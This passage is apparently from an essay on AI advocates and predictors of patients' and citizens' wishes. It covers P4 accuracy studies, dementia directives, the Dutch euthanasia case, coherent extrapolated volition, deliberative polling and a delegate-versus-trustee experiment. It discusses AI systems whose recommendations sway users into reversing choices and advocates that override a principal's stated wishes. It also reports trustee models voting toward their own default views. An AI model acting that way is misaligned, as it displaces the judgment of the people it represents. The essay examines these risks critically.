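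Earp and colleagues have not finished a prototype of the P4. The closest working system is described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. The researchers built one model from demographic data, another from information likely to be in health records, and a third from richer information about individual preferences. All three predicted participants' choices better than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. Earp and colleagues point out that two of the researchers had previously criticized the P4 as technically overoptimistic.

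None of the three models learned from a person's own writings. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, came a little closer by giving GPT-4 samples of a person's treatment choices and asking it to predict others. It was right about 70% of the time. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. So far, predictors perform about as well as relatives in the published studies. That makes them useful for a patient with no relatives, but it gives little reason to overrule a family.

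### Whose preference the model reports

Several critics doubt that a P4 would report an individual's wishes. The philosopher Mertes objects that AI can only draw probabilistic conclusions about groups, so presenting them as one patient's wishes is misleading (reported in Marchegiani, 2026, *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*). Starke and Jox, from the Swiss study, raised a related worry that a tuned model might still fall back on the most common view in its original training data, even when the patient held the opposite one.

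Earp and colleagues regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can adjust how strongly the patient's own text outweighs the original training, and only experiments will show how well that works. They would test a P4 the way researchers test relatives, by comparing its predictions with the answers of people who can still decide. That is a reasonable reply, but an average score would not be enough, because the stroke study shows that a predictor can score well while missing every dissenter. Testers would also need to report how often a P4 is right about people who disagree with the majority.

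Marchegiani's own objection is a dilemma. A P4 is supposed to be accurate and to base its answer on evidence about this patient's values. If the patient left relevant evidence, such as a message about life support, her family and doctors would do better to read it themselves, because fine-tuning strips away the date, the recipient and any sign that she was joking. If she left none, the model will still produce an answer from patterns in the general population, and may phrase it in her style, which her family could easily mistake for evidence of what she wanted.

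She proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's digital records and quote relevant passages, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against a treatment. The family and doctors would interpret them. This advocate would never write anything on the patient's behalf, so it could not attribute to the patient something they had not said. Its selection of passages could still mislead.

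The dilemma is less clear-cut when the evidence is plentiful but indirect. Suppose a woman never mentioned ventilators but wrote hundreds of messages about her independence, her faith and her dread of being a burden. No single passage settles whether she would accept a ventilator, and a model might combine them better than an exhausted son reading extracts. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a model predicted people's preferences and attitudes from interviews with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani replies that this model was given the transcripts when it made its predictions, whereas a P4 would have to learn from years of material through fine-tuning. A fair experiment would give some surrogates the retrieved passages and others the P4's prediction, and compare their accuracy.

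Critics also say that a language model cannot understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that if Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma, knowing this is useful even if nobody knows why. This is a better defence of a predictor than of an advocate, since an objection includes its reasons and a decision-maker may ask for them. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could also offer reasons for people to evaluate, such as a 1990 email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. A P4 that did this reliably would do much of what Marchegiani wants from her retriever.

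Relatives seem to like the idea of a predictor if it leaves them in charge. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using one, but a recurring theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five said they would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests, so a more accurate prediction would not have changed their decisions.

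The technology has a simpler use while the patient can still speak. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive, a document stating what treatment a person would want after losing capacity, which the patient would then correct and approve. Her approval would count as ratification, provided she read the draft critically. Funer and Hempeler (2026) likewise want more investment in digital tools that help people complete directives.

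### Fifteen people train an agent

A study in Singapore shows why that proviso matters. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026), Sim, Foong and colleagues built ACPAgent, a GPT-4o prototype that simulates training an AI proxy for end-of-life decisions. In four workshops, 15 people aged 40 and over chose the activities and goals of care that mattered to them and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to a patient with weeks to live whose relatives disagree. In each, they decided whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), then saw the agent's recommendation and reasoning. They could adjust their preferences between rounds.

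Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 86.7%. But in nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then changed their mind. The agent's recommendation matched the original choice in only 56 decisions, about 75%, which is close to the figures for human surrogates. Based on the choices that Sim and colleagues list, a rule that gave everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75. That rule requires knowing the participants' answers in advance, but a gap of three decisions is still little evidence that the agent had learned much about individuals.

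The nine reversals have two possible explanations. The agent may have shown people an implication of their own values that they had missed, in which case the revised answer was better informed and still their own. Or they may have deferred to a fluent argument from a system the researchers had introduced as personalized. One participant said the agent gave her words for feelings she could not express, while another complained that it was too agreeable and should have challenged him. Kenny Choo, who led the team, told Asia Research News, in *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, that high agreement could reflect acquiescence or automation bias, which is trusting a machine's output too readily. He also worries that people may adopt a position along with the model's phrasing and lose track of which values were theirs.

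Participants imagined that such an agent could help people work out their values, teach them about difficult decisions, act as a legal proxy, or act as a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. Some wanted it to resist their families. One man recalled that his mother had asked for a quiet death and that in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. Another participant said she would trust the agent over a doctor, who she thought would have to attempt CPR. Others insisted that a doctor or relative must make the final decision, and one wanted to know who owned the bot.

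Sim and colleagues describe an advocate that falls between a decision aid and a full proxy. It learns a person's wishes and speaks up for them but doesn't make the decision. They leave open whether it should repeat what the person said or argue on their behalf and adapt as they age. One woman's answers show the risk of arguing too freely. She chose CPR in most scenarios, although she knew it rarely works, because she wanted her children to feel that they had tried. An agent that assumed she cared only about her own outcome would have wrongly concluded that she should refuse it.

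A study of fifteen people can show that these hopes and reactions exist, and that an agent's explanation can change someone's stated choice within minutes, but it can't establish how accurate such an agent would be. The participants were mostly well educated, volunteered for a single session, and judged simplified scenarios while healthy enough to attend a workshop. Each made five decisions, so the 75 decisions are not independent, and the study did not compare the agent with human surrogates. Even so, NUS Medicine's project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* already cites the headline figure of 86.7% while describing plans to extend the prototype.

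### An earlier wish against a present one

Predictors are designed for patients who cannot say what they want. People with dementia can often express a wish, and it may contradict what they wrote years before. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that a patient's current attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right, not merely as evidence of what she used to think. Philosophers have argued for three decades about how much consideration they deserve.

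The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the earlier wish in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed her sandwiches, painted the same picture repeatedly and opened her mystery novels at random. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she later caught pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

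Dworkin thought that respecting Margo's autonomy required following the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. On his account, people value autonomy because it lets them shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do that, so only her earlier decision carries the authority of an autonomous choice. He also argued that she still has critical interests even though she can no longer think about them, much as a person can have an interest in keeping a promise she has forgotten. Treating her would therefore be worse for her by her own standards, however content she seems. Dworkin accepted that doctors might have other reasons to treat her, but he maintained that doing so would violate her autonomy.

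Replying in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser doubted that most people care as much about the overall shape of their lives as Dworkin supposed, since many take life a day at a time. People who write directives often know little about dementia and may imagine constant misery. Doctors must give a patient relevant information before she consents to surgery, but nobody has to inform her before she signs a directive, and once she has dementia she cannot revise it in light of experience. Dresser also asked whether someone whose memory and personality have changed so much is still the person who signed. Even if she is, the woman who would die of pneumonia if her directive were followed enjoys her life and no longer cares about the convictions behind it.

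Both wishes are Margo's own, so the dispute differs from a choice between what a person said and what an advocate predicts. She reflected on her earlier decision, so no one had to guess where reflection would lead. Dresser's argument about information gives the strongest reason to hesitate, because it applies even if Dworkin is right about autonomy. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be wretched, she was mistaken, and with better information she might not have refused it for the life she has now. If she knew she might be happy but refused because she did not want to be remembered that way, correcting the facts would not change her refusal.

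Agnieszka Jaworska argued in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, in the sense of thinking them worth wanting, even after they lose their grasp of their lives as a whole. A man who insists on taking part in research because he wants to help others is expressing a value, not just a desire. She thought carers should help patients act on such values. This gives an advocate a reason to ask why a patient objects before consulting a document.

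### The Dutch euthanasia case

Dutch courts have had to apply these arguments to a real patient. Under Dutch law, a written request for euthanasia can replace a spoken one when a patient can no longer express her will. A woman with Alzheimer's signed such a request, asking for euthanasia rather than life in an institution for people with dementia. She later revised it to say she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. After she moved into a nursing home in 2016, she sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes said it was not yet time.

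Her doctor, in consultation with the family, concluded that she was suffering unbearably and could no longer understand the question. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman stirred during the final injection, and relatives held her still. Prosecutors charged the doctor, but a court in The Hague cleared her in 2019.

On 21 April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld that decision and also overturned a disciplinary warning. It held that a doctor may act on a written request that a patient with advanced dementia made while she was competent, if the request covers the situation in which she can no longer express her will. The case must also meet the law's other conditions, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. The doctor may use other evidence to interpret an unclear request, and need not ask the patient to confirm it if she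 cannot understand the question.

Like Dworkin, the court gave a request that a patient wrote while competent authority over what she says after losing competence. But a doctor must still consider whether what she says or does shows that her condition is not the one she had in mind when she wrote. Margo would probably be safe under this rule, because Dutch law requires unbearable suffering and she was happy. The court also decided only what a doctor may do, since no Dutch doctor has to perform euthanasia.

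The revised wording is still troubling because the woman had reserved the judgment about timing for herself, and by 2016 she could no longer make it. Someone had to decide whether that clause was a condition that could no longer be met or part of a broader wish to avoid life in an institution. The doctor chose the broader reading and then acted on it. It would have been better if one person had spoken for the woman when she said it was not yet time, and someone else had decided. The secret sedation made this worse by removing her last chance to object. In November 2020 the Dutch euthanasia review committees revised their guidance, which now lets doctors sedate such patients beforehand if they expect agitation.

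### Will and preferences

A United Nations committee has rejected the assumption, shared by the Dutch court and the philosophers, that losing mental capacity reduces the authority of what a person says now. The committee monitors the 2006 Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, whose Article 12 guarantees disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the committee argued that states must not take away someone's right to make legally effective decisions because she fails a test of mental ability. It said states should replace substitute decision-making with support, such as a trusted person who explains the options or interprets unusual ways of communicating.

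If nobody can determine what a person wants even after significant efforts, the committee requires "the best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgment about her best interests. This resembles substituted judgment, since somebody still has to infer what she would choose. But the interpreter starts with the person as she is, including her gestures, habits and reactions, and does not need to imagine a competent version of her. Substituted judgment is of as little use for a man who has never spoken as it is for a baby, but an interpreter could notice that he relaxes with one carer and pulls away from another.

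The committee's approach would make an advocate's job harder. A nurse or an AI system could not use a patient's diagnosis to dismiss her "no". Either would have to try different words, at different times of day and with different people present, before concluding that nobody could tell what she meant. The committee also calls for safeguards against undue influence, since a supporter who explains the options can steer the patient's answer.

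Critics think the committee went too far. In *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015), Freeman and colleagues argued that forbidding all involuntary treatment could cause people with severe mental illness to lose their health and even their liberty. For example, a man who refuses medication during a psychotic crisis might end up in prison for something he would never have done when well. Supporters of the committee answer that officials have long used capacity tests to override disabled people for choices that others may make freely. When Australia and Canada joined the treaty, they declared that they understood it to permit substitute decision-making in some circumstances. The committee's comments are non-binding guidance for states.

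In a 2019 article in *World Psychiatry*, the psychiatrist George Szmukler pointed out that a person's will and preferences, which usually agree, can conflict in a crisis. He defines will as her deeply held and fairly stable values, and preferences as what she is inclined towards at the moment. When the two conflict, an instruction to respect both doesn't settle which to follow. Szmukler would favour the will. This helps with the man in the psychotic crisis, who may recover and say that others spoke for him correctly. In Margo's case it leads back towards Dworkin's position, and she will never recover to say whether others spoke for her correctly.

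The committee's treatment of advance directives does not resolve her case either. The committee says that the person who writes a directive should decide when it takes effect and when it lapses, and that an assessment of mental capacity should not be the trigger. Margo could have written that any later sign of enjoying life cancels her refusal, or that no such sign does. Few people think to include either instruction. An AI advocate that helped someone draft her directive could ask her whether later enjoyment should cancel a refusal while she can still answer, and keep her reply in her own words for whoever later speaks for her.

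## Coherent extrapolated volition and the ideal adviser

Margo had thought about refusing treatment before she signed her directive. Some philosophers give authority even to views a person has never held, if she would hold them after learning the facts and thinking clearly. They usually offer this as a theory of what is good for someone, or of what she has reason to do. An advocate that voices an idealized objection applies the theory to a harder case, because it reports that objection to a decision-maker while the person is saying something else.

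### Lonnie and his better-informed self

The philosopher Peter Railton set out the best-known version of the ideal adviser theory in two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body and surroundings and makes no mistakes in reasoning. On this account, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if Lonnie-Plus were about to be in Lonnie's position.

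Lonnie-Plus advises Lonnie and is not a model for him to copy. If the resident who opposes the clinic closure knew everything about the region's health service, she would have no use for a leaflet about the hospital bus, but she would still want her actual, less informed self to receive one.

Railton also thought that the advice must be based on ordinary facts. Lonnie-Plus recommends clear fluids because Lonnie is dehydrated, which a doctor could confirm without imagining a better-informed Lonnie. Lonnie might also discover that clear fluids help if he happened to drink some, felt better and began to want more. Railton believed that people often come to want what is in their interest through this kind of trial and error. An advocate could therefore support its forecast with something the resident can test, such as a trial journey to the hospital, rather than asking her to trust its picture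 of her wiser self.

### The case for looking past what people say

An advocate that does exactly what it was told can work against the person's reasons for objecting. Yudkowsky (2004) illustrates this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A follows his request but disappoints him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

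The resident could be in the same position. Suppose she opposes the closure mainly to keep her mother safe, and the board would spend the savings on an ambulance that could reach her mother sooner than the clinic's doctor can. An advocate that voiced her objection and persuaded the board to keep the clinic would leave her mother in more danger.

Idealizing can correct mistakes of moral judgment as well as mistakes of fact. People often distrust their own present views, so they wait until morning to answer an angry letter or ask a friend whether they are being unfair. Later they may be ashamed of what they once defended. Yudkowsky notes that many Americans in 2004 could still remember segregated buses, and asks which of today's normal practices will look as bad. A white passenger who objected to sitting beside Black passengers may have held principles of fairness that would have led him to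 drop the objection if he had applied them consistently. An advocate limited to his stated objections would still have pressed it.

Defenders can also argue that asking what people would want on reflection respects them more than judging what is best for them, because it starts from their own values. This argument is strongest when the resident's stated objection works against something she cares about more, and she has no chance to discover this before the board decides.

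### What coherent extrapolated volition would extrapolate

Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), asked what goal people should give a superintelligent AI. He thought a short list of moral principles would omit much of what people care about and preserve its writers' mistakes. He proposed that the AI instead work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition and act on that.

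The AI would start from a detailed model of each person's mind and predict how that person's wishes would change under four improvements:

- The person knows more. Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- The person thinks faster and better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
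- The person is more like the person they wish to be. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes one day to hate nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI would not count it as part of his volition.
- The person has grown up further together with others. People form opinions in company, so the AI should not predict what each of them would think alone in a padded cell.

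People's wishes would also determine the method. The AI would count only the desires a person would want it to count, and it could rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that.

An informed objection uses only one of these improvements, better knowledge. Changing the resident's character is the most intrusive, because the advocate has to decide which of her motives she would disown. For example, the resident distrusts the health board, and she may call this a prejudice one day and a lesson of experience the next.

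Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how much to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when a man would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. If the distance is short, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. If it is medium, she would first need long education and argument, and if it is long, she would find the result incomprehensible. Correcting the resident's figure for the journey involves a short distance, but telling the board that she would accept the closure in return for home visits may involve a medium one.

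### When the results disagree

If people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI would look for coherence, which is strong agreement without strong opposition. So a firm and consistent preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. If the results were too chaotic to interpret, the AI would leave the question open and ask a programmer, or shut itself down.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose people's distant future selves would very probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons no one today could understand. He thought this would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill present lives with cheesecake. Because a rule that requires compromise is hard to remove by compromise, he changed his mind within the same essay and moved these rules from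 the AI's starting design to the optional features of a world people might choose to live in.

The preference for "no" over "yes" is still useful to someone designing an advocate. If the advocate predicts that the resident would, on reflection, object to a part of the plan she now accepts, it can warn her on fairly weak evidence, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes of her time. If it predicts that she would drop an objection she now makes, it should need far stronger evidence before leaving that objection out, because its silence would let the board go ahead.

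In other ways the proposal is a poor model for representing dissent. Its output is a collective decision, and Yudkowsky admitted that a coherent 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He saw no way to rule this out without the programmers in effect taking over the world. At most, he thought, they might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He hesitated even over that, because an American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage and tried to prevent everything that led to it. By the same reasoning, the resident's refusal to ratify a forecast doesn't prove the forecast wrong, although it does show that she doesn't hold the view today.

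Yudkowsky also thought that human helpers should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. He argued that people predict one another too unreliably and are too fond of interfering in each other's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky relaxed this rule only for a superintelligence with a detailed model of Fred's mind. Researchers have tested predictors of patients' wishes and found that they do about as well as relatives, so his rule for human helpers is the better guide for an AI advocate now.

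Yudkowsky did not think that anyone had to defer to humanity's extrapolated volition. If it did something he disagreed with, he would feel no obligation to change his opinion. He expected that an AI that argued with people or displayed its reasoning would harm them, because he thought people should work out their own philosophies. He wanted an AI that would "shut up and help". An advocate can't help silently, because its job is to tell someone else what its principal thinks.

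### Can one adviser know every life?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that anyone could have the knowledge Railton's account requires. An adviser who compares all the lives open to the resident must know what each is like to live, which written reports may not convey. If she lives them one after another, then after a career in a city hospital she can no longer experience what it is like to spend a whole life in the village and know nothing else. If she forgets each life before beginning the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she has many sets of memories, each with its own standards for judging the others, and may be unable to combine them into one verdict.

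Sobel added that such a perfected being might give the resident terrible advice. It might see her ordinary life the way she would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

One reply to Sobel's objection is to give up the single adviser. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested that several idealized versions of a person, each with different experiences, could negotiate in a kind of parliament. No single mind would have to know what every life is like, though someone would still have to write the voting rules. For advocacy, a simpler reply is that the resident only needs to compare two ways of caring for her mother, not rank all possible lives, and she can learn a good deal about the hospital by spending an afternoon there. The objection is therefore much more damaging to a complete theory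 of well-being than to a modest forecast about a clinic.

### Why should her improved self have authority?

Connie Rosati objected in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that full information would change what a person notices, what moves her and perhaps her whole character, as well as what she knows. A fully informed version of the resident may care about different things than the resident does, and the resident can reasonably ask why the advice of that version should count as her own view. Knowing more isn't enough, since a well-informed stranger could also know more.

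Railton has a partial answer, because his adviser must recommend what would suit the actual person in her actual position. Rosati offered a better one in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). She proposed that what someone would care about under idealized conditions matters only if she would care about that fact now, when thinking calmly and not overlooking readily available information. The idealized self's authority then depends on the actual person, who can accept some improvements and refuse others.

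An advocate could apply this by asking the resident, at a quiet moment, which of her possible later opinions she would trust. She might trust the one she would form after a visit to the hospital or a long talk with her sister, but not one formed after a year of reading health budgets. Her answer would help the advocate make a forecast that she has some reason to accept. It would also limit how far the advocate could depart from her present views, since few people would agree in advance to be represented by a version of themselves they could not understand.

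### Why idealize if attitudes are what matter?

David Enoch raised a more basic problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). To find out the time, it is best to ask someone with good eyesight, good light and an accurate watch. Those conditions are ideal because they help the person detect a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. But some philosophers hold that a person's attitudes make things valuable for her. On their view, there is no independent truth to detect, so it is unclear why they prefer the attitudes she would have if she were better informed to the ones she actually has. If they idealize only to avoid embarrassing conclusions, their theory looks contrived.

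Sobel has his own doubts about full information, but he gave one of the best replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), where he argues that information matters because people need it to know what they are for or against. Fred's wish for box A was really a wish for the diamond, and the resident was objecting partly to an hour-long journey that the closure would not cause. Correcting her mistake connects her attitude to what it was supposed to be about. The philosopher Dale Dorsey also argues that subjectivism itself requires idealizing people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

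Sobel's reply supports voicing an informed objection better than it supports voicing an idealized one. Once the resident knows the journey time, she knows what she is objecting to. Making her more patient, consistent or generous would change the person who objects, and Enoch could still ask why that person's attitudes should replace hers.

### Two ways for the resident to think it over

Even if an advocate could answer all these objections and predict perfectly how the resident would reflect, it would still have to decide what kind of reflection to predict. Facts alone don't determine how the resident should weigh a general principle against a strong conviction about one case. She may have no settled opinion on this, and asking what she would choose after ideal reflection is circular. Almost any process that changed her values could also leave her approving of the process. For example, a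 novel might turn generous readers into egoists without telling them anything false, and they would then see as education a change they might earlier have called brainwashing.

In the clinic example, suppose the resident believes that the health service should spend its money where it prevents the most deaths, and also that a village should never lose its only doctor. The clinic's budget would save more lives in the hospital's stroke unit, so she can't fully honour both beliefs. An advocate predicts what she would think after a year of reflection, in which she sees accurate figures, visits the hospital, talks to her neighbours and makes her views consistent.

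In one version of that year, she keeps her general principles and tests her particular attachments against them. She realizes she would support closing a similar clinic in a village she had never visited. She decides she has been partial to her own village and gives up the belief that it must keep its doctor. By the end of the year, she objects to any plan that keeps the clinic open at the expense of the stroke unit.

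In another version, she starts from the judgments she is surest of and revises any principle that conflicts with them. She is certain it would be wrong to leave the oldest villagers without a doctor who knows them, so she decides preventing deaths can't be the only purpose of a health service. By the end of the year, she objects to the closure even if the board consults the village and pays for home visits.

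Both methods are respectable. Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium, which means balancing principles against particular judgments, allow people to adjust either and have not agreed on how much weight each should get. Both versions of the resident know the same facts, hold internally consistent views and approve of how they reached them, but they would ask the board for opposite decisions.

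Whoever chooses the procedure therefore determines what the advocate objects to. If the board supplied the advocates and had them put principles first, they could report that villagers across the region would support its closures on reflection. A campaign group could supply advocates that put convictions first and report that the villagers would oppose the closures. Neither report would need to contain a factual error, so an auditor who checked only the facts would approve both. The auditor would also need to know which procedure each advocate used and who chose it.

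The best reply is that different ways of reflecting may often agree, and that a concept can be useful even if its boundaries are vague. No plausible way of reflecting would lead the resident to want the board to lie to her neighbours. Yudkowsky would treat the split over the clinic as spread and leave the question open. He also accepted that different starting designs might lead to different final answers for humanity, as long as each produced a good place to live. An advocate could likewise predict the results of several kinds of reflection and report only what they have in common. Both versions of the resident could still complain that nobody asked the village, but she has already said that herself. The advocate has no forecast to offer on the closure, where she might have needed one.

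A person may have no settled view for an advocate to predict. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) argues that people partly create their values by choosing, so it may not always make sense to look for true values that existed before the choice. In the paper's example, an environmentalist whose family lives a long flight away cares about both her carbon footprint and her family, and may find out which matters more to her only by deciding whether to travel. An adviser could help her think about the decision, but an advocate that announced the result before she had decided would be making the decision for her.

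The resident could avoid part of the problem by choosing the procedure herself. But in the time it took to explain the choice to her, the advocate could probably have shown her the figures and asked what she thought.

### People who did reflect

Researchers have also studied what happens when people actually reflect. In a deliberative poll, organizers ask a representative sample of people for their opinions, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, then ask again. *America in One Room* brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They received briefing papers, talked in small groups with moderators, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Participants did not have to reach agreement, and a control group answered the same questions without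 attending.

James Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that Democrats and Republicans had moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and disliked each other less. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live and work in the United States fell from about 80% to about 40%. Democrats became less enthusiastic about some expensive social programmes. Because the study had a control group, the week's news is unlikely to explain these changes. In a follow-up, Fishkin and colleagues also found that participants and the control group voted differently about a year later.

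This is good evidence that people's stated views can differ greatly from the ones they would hold after a few days of discussion, but much weaker evidence that anyone can predict how one person's views will change. About half of the Republicans who had supported the immigration proposal stopped supporting it, if few moved the other way. Even an advocate that knew the group result in advance could have predicted whether a particular supporter would change their mind only slightly better than chance. The organizers also chose the briefing papers, the experts and the rules for discussion. They tried to be fair, but a weekend with only one's own party, or at the border, might have changed people's views differently.

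Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, studied how individuals reflect in conversation with a language model. In their first experiment, 21 people judged whether a computer-controlled farmer was behaving respectfully as it picked apples near other farmers' orchards. Each person commented on a few examples. The model, GPT-3.5, then listed features the person might be using to decide and others they might consider. The person accepted or rejected these, then explained their judgment of an example that was difficult for the model. The conversation took 16 minutes on average. Participants then judged 50 more scenes, and the researchers tested how well the model predicted their answers.

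The model was right 68% of the time after a reflective conversation and 59% of the time when it saw only examples and explanations, on a measure that corrects for uneven numbers of respectful and disrespectful scenes. In a second experiment, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable crash, and the figures were 65% and 53%. That gain was less certain because the group was so small. A conventional model trained on 30 of a person's own decisions was right 79% of the time in the car experiment and 59% in the farming one. People disagreed widely about respect, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set of features. Reflective conversation seems most useful when people disagree and the system has few examples from each of them.

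These results don't show that the conversations revealed views people already had. Seven of the 21 participants in the farming experiment revised their initial judgments. In interviews, several said the model's suggestions had changed their idea of respect, though at least one kept their original view. Participants judged the 50 scenes after the conversation, so the model may have been predicting opinions it had helped to form. It also had more text about each person than the comparison system did, which could have improved its predictions even if nobody had reflected. An advocate's developers would need to record a person's objection before and after the conversation, and Blair and colleagues did not compare predictions against both.

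### Reasoning with the principal

A personal adviser that talks to someone for years will sometimes have to decide whether she has changed her mind. Lang's *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) imagines an adviser that keeps models of both the person its user is and the person she wants to be, and gives advice that brings her closer to the second. Suppose she wanted to be a vegetarian, and now says that she doesn't care about eating meat. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her values, or she may be making an excuse because she finds vegetarianism difficult. The adviser can't recognize real growth if it always keeps to her old values, but it will indulge every lapse if it accepts each new statement.

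Lang proposes that the adviser and user settle the question by "co-reasoning". The adviser asks the user whether she used to hold the value, how she felt when it gave her the advice, and what has changed. It must also be able to explain its own doubts. A sudden, major and poorly explained change needs more justification than a small one with an obvious cause. If they can't settle the matter, the adviser leaves its models as they are and waits for more evidence. Guilt may suggest that she still holds the old value, but it is not conclusive. Huckleberry Finn, for example, feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, even though he is right to help him.

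The proposal has advantages over silent prediction because the person can supply facts about her life that the system lacks, and she takes part in any change to its picture of her. Lang reports the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's objection that a personalized model is meant to predict what a person has to decide for herself. Lang answers that the objection applies to advisers that dictate to their users, but not to those that reason with them. It could also be raised against an advocate that sends a health board its forecast of the resident's considered view without talking to her.

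Co-reasoning carries a risk that Lang calls the interference problem. A user may defer to the machine, as some participants in the Singapore workshops may have done, and gradually adopt a false account of her own values. Lang suggests that advisers should by default influence people as little as they can, for example by stating facts in plain text. But advice must have some influence to be useful. Lang's argument is conceptual and does not test whether a system could reliably tell a changed value from an excuse, or whether users would tolerate its questions.

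Co-reasoning also needs a limit when the adviser becomes an advocate. Suppose the resident has opposed the closure for months, then takes a call from the board's chair and tells her advocate that she no longer minds. The advocate should ask her what changed. She may have learned about the home visits, or she may be afraid of losing her job at the hospital. If she is afraid, the advocate might help her find a safer way to object. If she gives no reason, an adviser can still have private doubts and raise the subject again later. But an advocate that keeps objecting in her name until she justifies herself has overruled her, even if it is right about why she gave in.

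## An experiment with AI delegates and AI trustees

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied where a language model gets its opinion when it departs from what the person it represents says. They had models vote on public policies for the same voters in two roles that political theorists have debated since Burke. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it judged which outcome would be better for the voter. The trustees' votes moved towards the model's own default position, most of all for Republicans.

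### One hundred invented voters

All the voters in the experiment were fictional. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made up 100 Americans with varied demographic features and wrote a detailed biography of each. Carlos Ramirez, for example, is a 29-year-old manager at a technology firm and a registered Democrat who volunteers at his church and cares about immigration reform. The group had 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents, and 36 of the 100 earned less than $50,000 a year.

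The voters voted on fifteen policies. Experts broadly agree on five of them: allowing genetically modified food, requiring vaccination for public school, keeping tariffs low, adding fluoride to water and limiting carbon emissions. The other ten are contested, and include abortion, immigration, universal healthcare, the minimum wage and prison sentences. Each policy had two opposing versions, such as a pension for everyone over 65 and pensions that people earn individually, so a model that tends to approve of whatever it reads would contradict itself by approving both.

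Fulay and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku. To find each model's default, they asked it, without mentioning any voter, whether it would support the policy and whether the policy would benefit society as a whole. On contested policies, the defaults leaned liberal. For example, all four models favoured universal healthcare and more immigration, and opposed stricter regulation of abortion. On the other five policies, the defaults matched the experts' views in 39 of 40 combinations of model and wording. The exception was Claude Sonnet, which rejected both a ban on genetically modified food and a proposal to allow it because it is safe.

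In the delegate condition, the model read a biography and predicted the person's vote. Fulay and colleagues worded this request in five ways, in case small changes in phrasing affected the answers.

### How a trustee's vote is calculated

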